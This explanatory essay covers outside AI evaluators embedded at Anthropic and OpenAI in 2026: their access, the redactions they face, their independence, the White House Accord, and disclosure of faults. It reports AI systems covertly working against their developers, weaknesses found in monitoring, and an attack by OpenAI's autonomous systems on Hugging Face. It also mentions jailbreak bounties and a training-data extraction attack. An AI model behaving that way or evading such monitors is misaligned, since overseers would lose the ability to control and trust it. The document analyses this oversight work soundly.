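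Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers. But they concede that a company may have less hold over visiting auditors than over its staff. Auditors can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Working on a company's premises and equipment reduces this risk because fewer secrets leave the company's systems.

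Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that has since gained some of the access the paper recommends. Their jobs gave them an interest in the paper's conclusion, though its technical arguments don't depend on that interest.

### The terms before autumn 2026

Companies had used outside evaluators for years, but on terms that let the companies control publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from its contracts. Evaluators signed non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's written approval to publish. Anything they learned from an unreleased model was confidential, and in one extract the terms of the agreement were confidential too. OpenAI offered to pay all its evaluators, though some declined, and it said payment never depended on the results.

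These reviews could still change what a company did. When OpenAI prepared to release an open model, evaluators recommended improvements to its test of how dangerous the model could become if a criminal fine-tuned it. OpenAI adopted some of the recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that external testing usually came too late. Evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, when the company might already have been using earlier versions internally for months. The paper's main example was an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. Apollo traced the attack to a much earlier stage of development than the one evaluators usually tested.

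On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down and proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies to verify the slowdown. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators similar access.

### METR at Anthropic

In October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six evaluators can use company equipment, workspace and internal tools. Boero (2026) confirms in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

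METR published its first two reports under the new access on 5 November. One, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed part of the company's August 2026 report, so Anthropic's claims determined what METR examined. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

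The other report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR wrote that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

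Readers can therefore see how far the conclusions depend on hidden evidence, but they can't check whether they would have interpreted it the same way. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the report had still raised concern about how close companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and that some people had called for new regulation.

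Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published two weeks earlier, under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had based the review on a single internal report, so there was less to redact. The later team faced no veto but lost most of its best evidence to redaction. Greater access gives a company more to redact, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of an evaluator's independence.

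### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring systems; some researchers |
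| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including what existing monitors missed | Versions of the model saved during the run; transcripts; monitoring records |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating on tasks | A handful of models, at least one of them internal; selected tests; many transcripts |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to monitor and debug training | Model internals |

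OpenAI and each evaluator agreed on a subject in advance. According to OpenAI's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR can choose its priorities and experiments within its subject. METR is also familiar with OpenAI's monitoring. In October, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported several new weaknesses in that monitoring after a three-week test.

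Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the terms on which outside evaluators work inside an AI company. Transluce's staff get six weeks on site from early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can say whether they affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted report.

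The most important restriction is that Transluce can't publish results about any model that OpenAI hasn't released, although it can test at least one internal model. If it had examined GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI withheld, the public would have learned nothing about that model from its report. The committee would have received the findings, but it is part of the organisation under audit.

Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months and plans two public reports. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee says, such as an engineer's remark that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds separate evidence,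 such as logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

NPR reported that many safety researchers thought these terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027.

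With Transluce only starting in December and Apollo staying for four months, the public will have to wait for most of the findings.

### Whether they are still third parties

Each of these evaluators has an agreement with the company it examines, so none is a third party in the sense used for the earlier cases. But they differ in how much they depend on the company.

METR and Transluce are non-profits with other sources of money. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so losing access to one company wouldn't bankrupt it. But it would lose the chance to do much of its work, and that risk may also make an evaluator cautious.

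Goodfire will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its analysis to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement may be very useful to OpenAI but looks more like contract work than an independent audit.

Anthropic's arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture is clearly commissioned. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, though Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement and says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess. Accenture is large enough to survive without this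 client, but the managers responsible for the contract still have a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

The pollution trial in Gujarat suggests that a central fund would help if somebody also assigned the auditors and checked their work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit evaluators and fund them independently. Such a body would have less effect on redactions, because a company could still refuse to let a centrally paid evaluator publish its secrets.

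Working alongside a company's staff threatens evaluators' independence, whoever funds them. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that evaluators who share an office and Friday drinks with employees will find it hard to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In related evidence from factory audits, inspectors were more lenient with sites they had visited before.

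Capture would do the most damage where readers can't see the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and an evaluator then reports that the risk is low. If the evaluator would report this for 95% of safe models and 30% of dangerous ones, the reader's estimate should fall to about 7%. If friendship with the staff has raised that 30% to 80%, the estimate should fall only to about 17%, even though the published report might look the same.

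But Chiodo also insists that auditors need access to people more than to documents, since a million files are useless to someone who doesn't know which ones matter. Von Arx similarly says employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI's restrictions may keep evaluators more distant from its staff, but they also make it harder for employees to warn evaluators. Replacing evaluators regularly might be better protection. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

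### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, released on 29 September 2026, is a voluntary agreement between companies and the US government. Companies that signed it are to monitor risks, set up internal controls, and bring in outside auditors or evaluators to assess whether the controls work. An independent board committee at each company is to oversee the findings and the response to them.

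Anthropic signed the Accord and cited it in October when announcing METR's access. In September, Anthropic had acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. OpenAI's statement to NPR suggests that there were still none in November. Each company therefore has to work out with its evaluators what counts as an adequate assessment.

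*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion article in Fortune, criticises the Accord for not defining who may carry out the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that had helped design the controls under review, or agree to a scope that left out the main risks. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so the accreditation the article recommends would favour firms like Schellman. The gap is still real, because two companies could both meet the commitment with audits of very different quality, as employers did under New York City's hiring law.

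OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but points out that the announcement doesn't mention Altman's earlier and stronger promise. A loosely worded agreement can make it easier for a company to meet its official obligations while doing less than it promised.

CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The subjects chosen for OpenAI's pilots give some support to the first worry. They mostly concern deception and loss of control, which may well be the gravest risks, but none covers whether ChatGPT serves some groups of users worse than others. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports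 that Bogen, a co-author of the CDT article and former responsible-AI lead at Meta, also argues that outside testing won't make advanced models safe by itself. METR can publish a disagreement with Anthropic, but it can't stop a model's training or release.

### A route for people without an agreement

Most people who find a fault in an AI system do not work for the company that makes it. Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* that reporting such faults is far less developed in AI than in software security. They propose a standard report form, legal protection for testers, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone affected.

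A standard report would identify the system and version, describe what happened and explain how to reproduce it. Staff could then check the claim without having to ask which model the person had used. People could use the same form to report security holes and other problems, such as discrimination or dangerous advice. As with a pooled database of complaints, it would be easier to use the reports to prove that failures exist than to estimate how common they are.

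Legal protection matters because the most useful tests often break a company's rules. A researcher who tries to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions looks much like a criminal who wants them. The company may close the researcher's account, and in the United States the researcher may also worry about laws on computer access and copyright. Longpre and colleagues want companies to promise not to punish good-faith research that follows published rules. Criminals could claim to be researchers, but the rules can reduce this risk by requiring testers to report what they find, avoid other people's data and stop once they have shown the fault. A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or third parties, so it can't remove all the risk to the researcher.

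The third proposal addresses faults that several companies' models share. Some attacks worked on both GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a researcher who told only OpenAI would have left Anthropic's users exposed. A coordinating body could send one report to every affected developer and set a date for publication.

Security researchers usually give a company a fixed period to fix a fault before they describe it publicly. In 2023 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever could make it output parts of its training data, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. The deadline protects users while the company works on the problem and prevents the company from postponing publication indefinitely. OpenAI's 2025 contracts gave paid evaluators no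 such guarantee, because they required OpenAI's written approval for publication.

Companies have adopted parts of these ideas. In May 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many questions. That July OpenAI offered the same amount for one that got past its ChatGPT agent's biology safeguards. These bounties pay outsiders to look for serious faults and give them permission to do so. But each covered one narrow kind of fault, and OpenAI's participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Someone who discovered that the same agent gave worse medical advice to women could not have claimed the prize, and the program's rules would not have protected them.
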